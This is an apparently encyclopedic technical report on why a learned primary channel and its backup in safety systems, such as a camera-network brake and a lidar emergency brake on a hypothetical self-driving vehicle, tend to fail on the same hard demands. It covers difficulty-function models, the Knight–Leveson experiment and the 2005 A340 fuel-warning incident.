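# Dependent failures between a learned primary channel and its backup in safety systems

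## Two-channel safety systems and the reliability asked of them

A two-channel safety system has a primary channel, which does the main job, and a backup channel, which keeps the system safe when the primary fails. Engineers use two channels when a single channel would fail too often, or when nobody could show that it fails rarely enough. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives the example of heart pacemakers, some of which have a purely hardware "safety core" as a backup to the more complex firmware that normally runs them.

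In many newer systems the primary channel is a trained model, software that learns its behaviour from example data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Nobody can list in advance all the inputs on which such a model will go wrong, so a backup is an obvious precaution. It is then harder than it looks to decide how often each channel may fail.

The example throughout this report is a hypothetical self-driving vehicle, and all figures for it are invented. The vehicle's primary channel, channel A, is a neural network that detects obstacles in camera images and brakes for them. Its backup, channel B, is an emergency brake that uses lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing laser pulses. Channel B has no learned parts. A fixed rule applies the brakes when enough laser returns come from something in the vehicle's path and within its stopping distance.

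A demand is an occasion on which the system must act correctly to prevent harm. For the vehicle, a demand arises when it will hit an obstacle unless it brakes. Either channel can apply the brakes, so a collision follows only if both fail on the same demand. Engineers call this a one-out-of-two (1oo2) system, meaning that it stays safe if either channel works. The Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain has such a pair of protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down.

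### Backups that act and monitors that raise an alarm

Channel B brakes without any signal from channel A. Other designs instead have a monitor that checks the primary and raises an alarm when something is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby explain that other equipment stops using the primary's output once the alarm is on. This turns a malfunction into a loss of function, which some larger system has to make up for. That works better for an aircraft, which has several engines and several sources of air data, than for a car at speed.

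An alarm also does nothing unless something responds to it. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling fuel transfer was giving correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate unit checked the fuel levels and could generate a warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that unit unless both fuel-control computers had failed, and one of them still counted as healthy. Littlewood and Rushby think this rule was probably meant to avoid false alarms.

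Aviation engineers have standard patterns for both arrangements. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) examined these patterns for use with machine learning. In the usual backup pattern, the primary must detect its own failure, stop, and alert the backup to take over. Fenn and colleagues found little evidence that learned components can diagnose themselves this way. The lidar brake avoids this problem because it runs all the time and uses its own sensor. Another pattern combines the two ideas, using a monitor to switch control from the complex function to a simpler one.

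### Missed actions and needless ones

A channel can fail by omission, when it does not act on a demand, or by commission, when it acts without one. Letting either channel brake makes omissions rarer but needless braking more common, because the vehicle misses an obstacle only if both channels miss it but brakes needlessly if either channel does. Lidar can cause needless braking by detecting objects that are not there. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) gives the example of a "ghost" object that appears when laser pulses reflect off particles in the air.

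Engineers disagree about how much needless braking matters. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (Weast, 2020), a paper from the chipmaker Intel, treats it as a matter of comfort because it causes no crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. The same paper notes that human drivers often follow too closely, so this condition often fails. The 2017 model counts detecting an object that isn't there, as well as missing a real one, as a safety-critical mistake, and sets a target of fewer than one such mistake per billion hours. Littlewood and Rushby assign a separate loss to each kind of failure and add up the risks. In their analysis, adding a backup channel introduces a new risk, that the backup will act needlessly.

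The probabilities that follow count missed actions. A full specification for the vehicle would also need a ceiling on needless braking.

### Probability of failure on demand

The usual measure for a system of this kind is the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that a channel or system fails on a demand drawn at random from real operation. The system pfd is the chance that the primary and backup both fail on the same demand. The target for the vehicle is a system pfd of 1 in 100,000.

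"Drawn at random from real operation" is an important part of the definition. It ties the pfd to a demand profile, which records how often each kind of demand occurs in use. For a classifier, a model that assigns each input to a category, the link is exact. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, write the error of a trained network as

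$$G = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}[f(x) \neq y(x)] \cdot Op(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's answer for input $x$, $y(x)$ is the right answer, and the bracketed term is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. $Op(x)$ is the probability that $x$ is the next input in operation. The sum therefore adds up the probabilities of all the inputs that the network gets wrong, which gives the pfd if each input is a demand.

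Accuracy on a test set matches accuracy on the road only if both have the same mix of inputs. Suppose a traffic-light classifier, also invented, errs on 1 picture in 1,000 in ordinary daylight and on 1 in 20 when the sun is low. On a test set split evenly between the two conditions, its error rate is about 2.6%. On roads where low sun makes up 2% of the pictures, the rate is about 0.2%. On a westbound evening route where low sun makes up 20%, the same classifier's error rate is 1.1%.

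Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use a similar weighted error and point out that only some misclassifications bear on safety. Reading a red light as green is dangerous, while reading green as red mostly causes delay. The error rate also depends on what counts as one input. Zhao and colleagues treat a camera image as a demand, but an obstacle stays in view for many images, and Weast asks whether a sensor that detects an object in 59 frames out of 60 has failed at all. For the vehicle, the sensible unit is the whole encounter with an obstacle, and channel A fails on it if the vehicle does not brake in time. An error rate per image is only a starting point for estimating how often that happens.

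*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) tries to derive the failure rate of the whole vehicle from its perception error rate, allowing for errors that other components or the traffic situation make harmless. Using data from German motorways, it estimates that a vehicle meant to run a million hours between failures needs a perception error rate below 1 in 100,000. Such models are not settled practice. Fenn and colleagues wrote in 2023 that aviation, at least, had no broadly accepted technique for determining the failure rates of learned components.

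### Failures per demand and failures per hour

Many safety targets come as a rate per hour instead. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, explain the reason for having two measures. A safety system that seldom has to act can be broken for months without harm, so what matters is the chance that it is in a failed state when a demand arrives. If a system works constantly, as flight-control software does, a failure may lead straight to an accident, and what matters is how often it fails. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, puts the dividing line at about one demand a year. It grades safety functions into four safety integrity levels, with a separate scale for each measure, which Intertek (2026) sets side by side:

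| Safety integrity level | Seldom demanded: probability of dangerous failure on demand | Often or constantly demanded: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (strictest) | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Multiplying the pfd by the number of demands per hour gives the rate of missed actions per hour. If the vehicle meets one demand in every 100 hours of driving, its target of 10⁻⁵ per demand amounts to 10⁻⁷ per hour. The right-hand column applies because the vehicle meets far more than one demand a year. In that column the target is at the strict end of level 2, whereas in the middle column it would be at the strict end of level 4. The two scales agree only for a system that meets one demand in 10,000 hours, a little over a year, so a pfd target is incomplete without a stated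 demand rate.

### Where the system target comes from

Backup channels are a form of defence in depth, in which designers layer several protections so that no single failure leads to harm. The reliability target applies to the layers together, and designers must derive each layer's requirement from it.

Littlewood and Rushby repeat a simple derivation of civil aviation's familiar figure of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ hours. Suppose each aircraft has ten critical systems, each of which can fail catastrophically in ten ways. For the fleet to complete its life without any of these hundred failures, each can occur no more than about once in 10⁹ hours.

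Road vehicles have no single agreed reliability target. The European Union's regulation on fully automated vehicles (EUR-Lex) gives an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles, which require automated driving to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). An official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected the rules to take effect in January 2027.

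Dong and colleagues also find comparison with people the most promising approach for learned systems in general. They compare it with older principles, such as the British one that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable and the French railway rule that a new system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. The comparison needs a human accident rate and a margin by which the system should improve on it. Weast puts the human rate at one injury accident in about 50,000 hours of driving. A vehicle twenty times better would have one in a million hours, but a million such vehicles on the road together would still have one every hour on average.

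To derive a requirement for obstacle braking from these figures, the maker of the hypothetical vehicle would have to set aside part of the total for other hazards and estimate how often obstacles appear and how often a missed one causes injury. The resulting requirement would be something like 1 in 100,000.

### Dividing the target between two channels

Each channel now needs its own requirement, since different teams or even companies may build and test the two separately. If the channels fail independently, the system's pfd is the product of theirs. Two channels that each fail on no more than 1 demand in 316 would then give a system pfd of about 1 in 100,000, which meets the vehicle's target. Standard methods involve the same calculation. Dong and colleagues break system targets down with fault trees, diagrams of how component failures combine into system failures. In such a tree, the two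 channels of a one-out-of-two system meet at an AND gate, where probabilities are ordinarily multiplied.

Weast applies this reasoning to real vehicles, proposing one sensing subsystem that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and lidar, each good enough to drive the vehicle without the other. If each goes 10,000 hours between relevant failures, Weast multiplies the two figures to get 100 million hours for the pair, ten times the stated goal of 10 million. This approach would require much less testing. A hundred vehicles could demonstrate 10,000 hours in a few months, whereas demonstrating 10 million hours without an incident would take some 300 million miles of driving at 30 miles an hour.

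All of this depends on independence. What always holds is

$$P(\text{A and B fail}) = P(\text{A fails}) \times P(\text{B fails} \mid \text{A fails})$$

where the last term is the chance that B fails on a demand on which A has failed. Putting B's ordinary pfd in its place is correct only if A's failure leaves B's chance of failing unchanged. Separate sensors do not establish that. They guarantee that mud on a camera lens will not disable the lidar, but the obstacle in the road is the same for both channels. In the worst case, two channels with a pfd of 1 in 316 fail on exactly the same demands, and the system pfd is also 1 in 316, about 300 times the target. Separate tests of the two channels would give the same results either way. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) reaches the same conclusion about redundant neural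 networks: testing each one separately saves data only if their failures are independent.

Littlewood and Rushby consider it settled that, for conventional software, two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands do not justify a claim of one failure in a million. The true figure will generally be worse, though the second channel may still bring a large benefit. Zhao and colleagues met the same problem in 2020 while constructing a safety argument for neural networks. Their method could build confidence that a network meets a given probability of failure on demand (pfd), but when the network is one channel of a one-out-of-two system, they had no general way to derive its required pfd from the system requirement. They called this an open challenge, because a hard demand is likely to make both channels fail, and pointed to research on special cases, such as pairs with one hardware-only channel.

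## Why a hard demand tends to defeat both channels

Two channels that share no parts and come from teams that never meet can still fail together far more often than the product of their probabilities of failure on demand implies. This usually happens because some demands are harder than others. Fog, for example, hides obstacles from a camera and weakens the laser pulses a lidar depends on. If channel A has just missed an obstacle, the vehicle is more likely than usual to be in fog, so channel B is more likely than usual to miss the same obstacle.

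Eckhardt and Lee (1985) turned this idea into a mathematical model in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, written for NASA about conventional programs. At the time, engineers hoped to make software very reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the versions run side by side.

### From one demand to the whole system

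The model starts from the difficulty function θ. For each demand, θ gives the probability that a channel built in a given way fails. A finished program normally either handles a particular input every time or fails on it every time, so for software the probability reflects uncertainty about which program the team will produce. Eckhardt and Lee imagine all the programs that programmers might have written for a specification, and θ(x) is the share of them that fail on demand x.

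*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a toy example with five possible demands and four possible programs. A team's chances of writing the four programs are 10%, 20%, 40% and 30% respectively. The first three programs all fail on the fourth demand, so its difficulty, the chance that a team's program fails on it, is 0.7. No program fails on the first demand, which makes up 99% of operation, so its difficulty is 0. Averaged over all five demands, a program's pfd is 0.0058. If two teams each write a program, the chance that both fail on the same demand is 0.0037, so the second program removes only about a third of the failures. If the programs failed independently, that chance would be the product of their pfds, 0.000034.

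The general result takes three steps. Let θ_A and θ_B be the difficulty functions of the two channels, and take one particular demand x. If the teams worked separately, the channels fail independently on that demand. Both figures already allow for how hard x is, so learning that A failed gives no further information about B:

$$P(\text{A and B fail on } x) = \theta_A(x)\,\theta_B(x)$$

The system pfd is the average of this over the demand profile, where Op(x) is again the probability that x is the next demand:

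$$\text{pfd}_{\text{system}} = \sum_x Op(x)\,\theta_A(x)\,\theta_B(x)$$

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the averages of θ_A and θ_B are simply the two channels' pfds. Therefore

$$\text{pfd}_{\text{system}} = \text{pfd}_A \times \text{pfd}_B + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

To calculate the covariance, take the amount by which each demand's difficulty for A exceeds A's average, multiply it by the corresponding amount for B, and average the results over the demand profile. The covariance is positive when demands that are unusually hard for A tend to be unusually hard for B. It is zero if either channel finds every demand equally hard. Dividing the formula by A's pfd gives the chance that the backup fails when it is needed:

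$$P(\text{B fails} \mid \text{A fails}) = \text{pfd}_B + \frac{\text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)}{\text{pfd}_A}$$

### The vehicle in fog

Suppose that 1% of the vehicle's demands arise in fog and the other 99% are easy. Within each group, all demands are equally difficult for a given channel.

| Demands | Share of demands | A fails | B fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
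| Hard (fog) | 1% | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| All | 100% | 0.299% | 0.199% | 0.0201% |

Each channel's pfd is below the 1 in 316 that seemed sufficient when the target was split equally. The product of the two pfds is 6.0 in a million, within the target of 10 in a million. The true system pfd is about 200 in a million, 34 times the product and 20 times the target. The covariance between the channels accounts for 97% of the system pfd.

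Fog makes up only 1% of demands but 67% of the demands on which A fails. B is therefore mostly needed in the conditions where it is weakest, and it fails on 6.7% of the demands that A fails on, compared with 0.2% of demands overall. Its coverage, the share of A's failures that it catches, is 93.3%, rather than the 99.8% one would expect from its overall pfd. The system still fails about 15 times less often than A would alone.

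Now suppose B handles fog well but has trouble with a different 1% of demands, such as those involving matt black objects, which reflect little laser light. B still fails on 10% of its hard demands and 0.1% of the rest, so its pfd is unchanged. The system pfd falls to 4.0 in a million, which is below the product of the two channels' pfds and a fiftieth of its previous value.

These calculations treat fog as a single demand class, a group of demands on which a channel's failure probability is constant. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2014), in *A conservative bound for the probability of failure*, point out that multiplying the channels' failure probabilities within a class is justified if at least one of them is constant there. If a class is too broad, both may vary within it, and multiplying their averages can miss some of the dependence. Suppose half of the foggy demands occur in light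 fog and half in dense fog. A fails on 5% of demands in light fog and 35% in dense fog, and B on 2% and 18%. Their averages in fog are still 20% and 10%, but they now fail together on 3.2% of foggy demands instead of 2%, and the system pfd rises to 3.2 in 10,000.

### Shared difficulty and different difficulties

Eckhardt and Lee considered channels drawn from the same population of programs. Both channels then have the same difficulty function, and the covariance becomes its variance:

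$$\text{pfd}_{\text{system}} = \text{pfd}^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

The variance in difficulty across demands cannot be negative, and it is zero only if all demands are equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. Channels developed in complete isolation should therefore be expected to fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

They compare this to tossing two similar coins. Under one condition each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another a 60% chance. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%. Neither coin affects the other, so the extra percentage point comes entirely from the condition they share.

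Failures can be dependent even when average difficulty is low, because the dependence comes from variation in difficulty. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, no program fails on about 99% of inputs, and the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With the variation assumed in the example, reaching that rate would take seventeen programs. For the vehicle, replacing the lidar brake with a second camera network trained in the same way as the first would give a system pfd of 4.0 in 10,000, about 45 times the product of the two channels' pfds.

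*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to channels developed by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, which gives the covariance formula above. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so the two channels can fail together less often than independent channels would, as the vehicle's channels do when B's hard demands are not the foggy ones. If the two methods are equally reliable overall, even a positive covariance leads to fewer joint failures than a shared difficulty function would.

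It is not safe to count on a negative covariance. Littlewood and colleagues describe an example that Littlewood and Miller found in data from an experiment in which researchers planted errors in programs. They call it rather contrived and saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) describes a range of possibilities, from channels that never fail on the same demand to channels that always do. Independence is a single point in that range, and there is no reason to expect a real pair of channels to be exactly independent.

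The same mathematics applies to hardware. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, describes a model that Hughes developed independently of Eckhardt and Lee. It covers any system in which components of the same design back each other up. Littlewood's example is an emergency cooling system with two similar pumps, either of which is enough. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably stressful for pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. In the extreme case, every pump fails in a tenth of environments and none fails in the rest, so the second pump brings no benefit. Even a simple backup with a fixed rule, such as the lidar brake, therefore has a difficulty function.

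All these results are averages over the channels that a development process might have produced, so an actual pair may do better or worse. Eckhardt and Lee note that two particular programs may have no failures in common even if they come from a population in which failures are independent, just as a fair coin may land heads twice in a row. The covariance formula still holds for a finished pair if each channel's θ is 1 on the demands it fails and 0 on the others. But using the formula would require knowing how both channels behave on every demand, and nobody knows that.

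### The Knight–Leveson experiment

The best-known test of independence is an experiment by the computer scientists Knight and Leveson, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out shared faults.

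The 27 programs then ran on a million further random tests. Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results differed from the corresponding result of a 28th program. The original version of that program had already run on several million test cases. They estimated that a million tests corresponded to about twenty years of operation.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests, and on two tests eight programs failed together. If failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would predict only about 126 tests with multiple failures. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

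Some overlaps were complete. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

The faults help to explain why. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results in borderline cases when a computer rounds numbers. In another part of the task, the program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. More than one programmer allowed for an angle of zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and a second program fail 37 times, and whenever the second failed, the first did too.

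Different faults could cause failures on the same test. Knight and Leveson report in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that many of the faults behind these failures seemed unrelated, and some were in entirely different parts of the programs. The faults were connected by what the programs had to compute for those inputs, as the difficulty model would predict.

### The dispute over the experiment

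The criticism came mainly from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes the method as a disciplined process, with requirements for diversity, communication protocols and rules for isolating the teams. The critics argued that the students had followed no such process, that their task was too small to allow much diversity, and that the programs had not been tested enough. They also cited their own experiment with six programs in six languages. Its developers removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair was identical.

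Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. They found no evidence of a statistical test in the UCLA group's published papers. They also argued that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ. Eckhardt later led a NASA study that included one of the critics, John Kelly. The team studied 20 programs developed by a method close to the UCLA group's and also rejected independence.

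The reply is convincing on independence, but Knight and Leveson acknowledged from the start that their experiment was limited. It involved one application and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and they did not know whether the result would extend to other programs. They also did not conclude that N-version programming is useless.

Redundancy helped a good deal on average. When Knight and Leveson combined the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 to 0.00004. In the NASA study it fell from 0.006 to 0.0002. The published counts of multiple failures imply that a randomly chosen one-out-of-two pair from the 27 programs would fail on about 13 tests in a million. That rate is about 54 times lower than a single program's and 36 times higher than independence would predict.

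Other studies also found a substantial benefit from diversity. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment with professional programmers in which a second version caught about 70% of the first version's failures. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) combine the Knight–Leveson results with those of a programming competition with thousands of entrants. They conclude that diversity makes failure ten to a hundred times less likely on average.

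An average is a poor guide to a particular system, though. Littlewood and colleagues note that some of the three-program combinations were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. The question has practical importance again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started using these models to produce many versions from one specification.

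### Difficulty for trained models

The model also applies to machine learning if we replace "programs that programmers might have written" with "models that training might have produced". The network that training produces depends partly on chance, such as its random starting weights and the order of its training examples, and partly on developers' choices, such as which pictures to collect and what size of network to use. For channel A, θ_A(x) is the share of the networks that could result that would fail on demand x.

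This share is easier to estimate for networks than for programs. Littlewood and colleagues thought the difficulty function could hardly ever be estimated in practice, because doing so would require many separately written programs. A developer who can train twenty networks can count how many of them miss a given obstacle. But if the networks all learn from the same pictures, the count does not measure how much another data set would have changed the result.

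Inputs that are rare in the training data tend to be hard for almost all of these networks. Training adjusts a network to reduce its average error over the examples, and if one picture in 50,000 shows an overturned lorry, getting it wrong hardly changes the average. Retraining from a different random start does not supply more examples. A second team that gathers its own pictures may not find many more either, because overturned lorries are rare on its roads too. Rarity does less harm when the unusual input resembles common ones, as when a car has an unusual colour but the usual shape.

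Ambiguous inputs, by contrast, are hard because the picture does not contain enough information. Suppose that of every 100 pictures with a certain faint grey patch, 95 show exhaust vapour and 5 show an animal, with nothing in the picture to tell them apart. Every network trained well to be right as often as possible will treat the patch as vapour, so they will all miss the animal. Training on more pictures of the same kind will only make them miss it more consistently. Developers can give missed obstacles more weight in training, but the vehicle will then brake for vapour. Resolving the ambiguity requires information from elsewhere, such as a lidar measurement, which helps only if the lidar can detect the animal.

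Further training can also concentrate the remaining failures on hard demands. Suppose that more data cuts channel A's failure rate on easy demands from 0.1% to 0.01% but makes no difference in fog. A's pfd falls by 30%, from 0.0030 to 0.0021, but the system pfd stays at 2.0 in 10,000 because almost all joint failures happen in fog. B now fails on 9.5% of A's failures, up from 6.7%.

Littlewood raised a similar concern about hardware, suggesting that the fraction of one channel's failures that also affect the others might grow as the channels improve. Engineers often assume this fraction is fixed, but Littlewood found little hard evidence either way. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models a related trade-off in conventional software, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse.

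Bloomfield and colleagues found a demand that caused problems for both channels while testing a real golf cart. The cart used a neural network to recognise objects in camera images, and its safety monitor included a lidar, partly to cover the camera's blind spot. In a laboratory test, the lidar either failed to detect an obstacle there or misjudged its distance. Earlier tests in simulation had not revealed the problem. One such case does not show how often the two channels would fail together, and published measurements for particular kinds of backup vary widely.

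### Difficulty and common causes

A common cause is one fault or event that disables both channels, such as the loss of a shared power supply. A difficult demand can make channels fail together even if they share nothing else. In fog, both of the vehicle's channels work as designed, and each has some chance of succeeding.

The Knight–Leveson programs illustrate the difference between a common cause and a task that is easy to get wrong. The programmers who forgot about the 180-degree angle made the same mistake separately, because that part of the geometry was easy to get wrong. If the specification had left out the same case, even a programmer who followed it perfectly would have produced a faulty program, and the specification would have been a common cause. Knight and Leveson believed that none of the shared faults came from the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped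 to correct. Two channels trained on the same wrongly labelled pictures would have a common cause of the same kind as a faulty specification.

Common causes and hard demands need different remedies. Engineers can find a common cause and then either correct it or give each channel its own supply, sensor or data. Separating the channels does not help with a hard demand such as fog. For that, engineers need a backup that has difficulty with different demands, or they need to improve one of the channels on the hard demands.

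The covariance formula can still include both. Bishop and colleagues treat a common cause as a kind of demand on which both channels are very likely to fail, such as an earthquake far beyond what either was designed to withstand. Suppose the vehicle's two channels share a power supply that is down on 1 demand in 100,000. This adds 10 in a million to the system pfd, which is small next to the 200 in a million from fog. But if B's hard demands were different from A's, the shared supply alone would raise the system pfd from 4 in a million to 14 in a million and put the vehicle over its target.

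## Choosing a backup that fails on different demands

Designers choosing a backup first look for common causes of failure in the parts and decisions that the two channels would share, and for operating conditions that are hard for both.

### Finding what two channels share

Engineers can start looking for shared parts with a diagram of the running system. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) draw a driving system as a set of functions, with an arrow wherever a fault in one can pass to another. On such a diagram, engineers can trace the arrows back from each channel and list everything it depends on. Anything on both lists can disable both channels. They should also trace the arrows forward to where the channels' outputs meet, because a fault there can cancel a correct decision by the backup.

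Two channels that exchange no data on the road may still have been trained on the same images or built to the same faulty specification. A diagram of the running system doesn't show this, so the development process needs a diagram too. The last step is to list the operating conditions and estimate how often each channel fails in each of them.

| What the channels may share | Question to ask | Example for the vehicle |
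|---|---|---|
| Sensors and signals | Does any sensor, clock, power supply or processing step feed both channels? | One clock sets the times of both camera images and laser returns |
| Training data and labels | Did both channels learn from the same examples, or did the same people label them? | People label obstacles using camera images, and a lidar network learns from their labels |
| Pretrained parts | Did both teams start from the same ready-made network? | Two camera networks are adaptations of one published model |
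| Requirements | Do both channels follow the same definition of what the vehicle must brake for? | Both specifications leave out animals shorter than 30 centimetres |
| Decision logic | Can anything ignore, delay or switch off the backup? | The software drops the lidar's braking request if the camera network reports a clear road |
| Operating conditions | Which conditions make both channels worse? | Fog, heavy rain, spray from lorries |

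Shared data can make both channels fail together even when the backup has no learned parts. The lidar brake needs a threshold for how many laser returns count as an obstacle. If engineers set it using the recordings that trained channel A, both channels may miss an obstacle that is absent from those recordings.

Pretrained parts are easy to overlook because separate teams often pick the same ones. Bloomfield and colleagues tested a golf cart that used YOLO, a family of ready-made object detectors. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) used one version of YOLO to detect pedestrians, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) used another to find runways.

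The primary channel and its backup can also share processing steps by accident. Fenn and colleagues describe the temptation to give a monitor inputs that the learned component has already cleaned up and rescaled. A fault in that processing then also reaches the monitor, so the processing needs the same level of assurance as the monitor.

If the channels must go on sharing an item, engineers should estimate how often it fails and add that to the system pfd.

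### How a shared rule silenced a working warning

Decision logic is easy to miss because it may belong to neither channel. It was the weak point in the Airbus A340 fuel emergency of February 2005, when a working low-fuel warning never reached the crew (Barnett, 2007, *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007*, UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch).

The aircraft had two computers for moving fuel between its tanks. Each assessed its own health, and the healthier one controlled the transfers while the other was on standby. About three hours into the flight, the controlling computer lost its connections to the valves, pumps and warning system.

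The standby computer should then have taken over, but earlier faults had probably lowered the standby's health rating, so the failed computer stayed in control. A check inside the failed computer calculated the fuel quantity by a different method. It should have shut that computer down when no low-fuel warning went out, but software errors prevented this.

The backup warning remained, but it could reach the crew only if both fuel computers had failed. The standby computer was still sending fuel quantities to the cockpit displays, so it counted as working. Apparently, this blocked the warning even though the computer was not working well enough to take over.

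The crew looked at the fuel display six times without noticing that fuel had stopped moving between the tanks. One engine ran out of fuel nearly eight hours after the transfers stopped. A second engine began to lose power but recovered when the crew opened the valves that let any tank feed any engine. Both fuel computers later passed bench tests.

Barnett recommended that the backup signal always trigger a warning, whatever the state of the other computers, and that a computer with failed outputs never be in charge. Airbus added direct wiring for the signal and changed the software so that either source could trigger the warning.

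Even then, judging by how fast the tank was emptying, the backup would have signalled only 20 to 25 minutes before the engine stopped. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks instead of waiting for one to run low. The first tank fell below its normal range within minutes of the failure, so this check could have raised the alarm hours earlier. They also expect it to cause few false alarms, which would remove the likely reason for ignoring the backup.

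The hypothetical vehicle could easily acquire a similar rule. Suppose the lidar brake stops the vehicle too often for harmless objects, so engineers program the vehicle to ignore it whenever the camera network confidently reports a clear road. Needless braking would fall, but the lidar could no longer help when the network confidently misses an obstacle.

### A second network or an ensemble

For some tasks, a second learned channel is almost the only option for a backup. A lidar cannot detect the colour of a traffic light, for example, and nobody has a simple fixed rule for recognising a pedestrian in a photograph. A second network can do the primary's whole job, but the two may share almost everything in the table.

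Developers can go further and train an ensemble, a group of networks for the same task that usually differ in their random starting weights. Suppose the vehicle brakes if any network in the ensemble detects an obstacle. On a demand of difficulty θ, all *k* networks fail with probability θ^k, so the ensemble's pfd is

$$\text{pfd}_k = \sum_x Op(x)\,\theta(x)^k$$

If every foggy demand has a difficulty of 20%, as in the earlier example, adding networks reduces the pfd from 3 in 1,000 for one network to 4 in 10,000 for two and 3 in a million for five.

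Now suppose that every network fails on a tenth of the foggy demands, because the training pictures contain nothing similar or the image contains too little information. On the other foggy demands, each network fails one time in nine. The average difficulty in fog is still 20%, so a single network performs as before. But two networks now fail together on 1.1 demands in 1,000, and adding more networks cannot bring the figure below 1 in 1,000.

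The value of an ensemble depends on how many demands all its members fail on. Developers can estimate this by training, for example, twenty networks and counting the obstacles that all twenty miss. Adding more networks of the same kind will not help with those obstacles, but using different training images, labels or sensors might.

Results from conventional software are a poor guide to choosing a backup network, because networks trained on the same images may fail on the same demands much more often than independently written programs do.

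Adding networks also adds false alarms. If each network brakes needlessly once in 1,000 hours, and always on different occasions, five networks do so once in 200 hours. Requiring a majority vote before braking would reduce false alarms but would give up most of the safety benefit. If five networks each fail independently on 20% of foggy demands, a majority of them fails on 5.8%, whereas all five fail on 0.03%.

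An ensemble can also serve as a monitor, with disagreement among its members as the warning sign. Bansal and colleagues note that such methods can flag unreliable outputs but cannot guarantee safety. The ensemble gives no warning when all its networks make the same mistake.

### Monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs

An input monitor rejects inputs on which the primary seems likely to fail, rather than repeating the primary's task. The system then does something safer, such as slowing down. The monitor can check each input against a written list of the conditions the system was designed for, or compare it with the training data.

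Dario and colleagues tried both kinds on a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the range set for a normal approach. Another measured the brightness, colour saturation, detail and number of edges in each picture and rejected pictures with extreme values. They also tested a monitor that compared the network's internal signals with those recorded when the network had been right.

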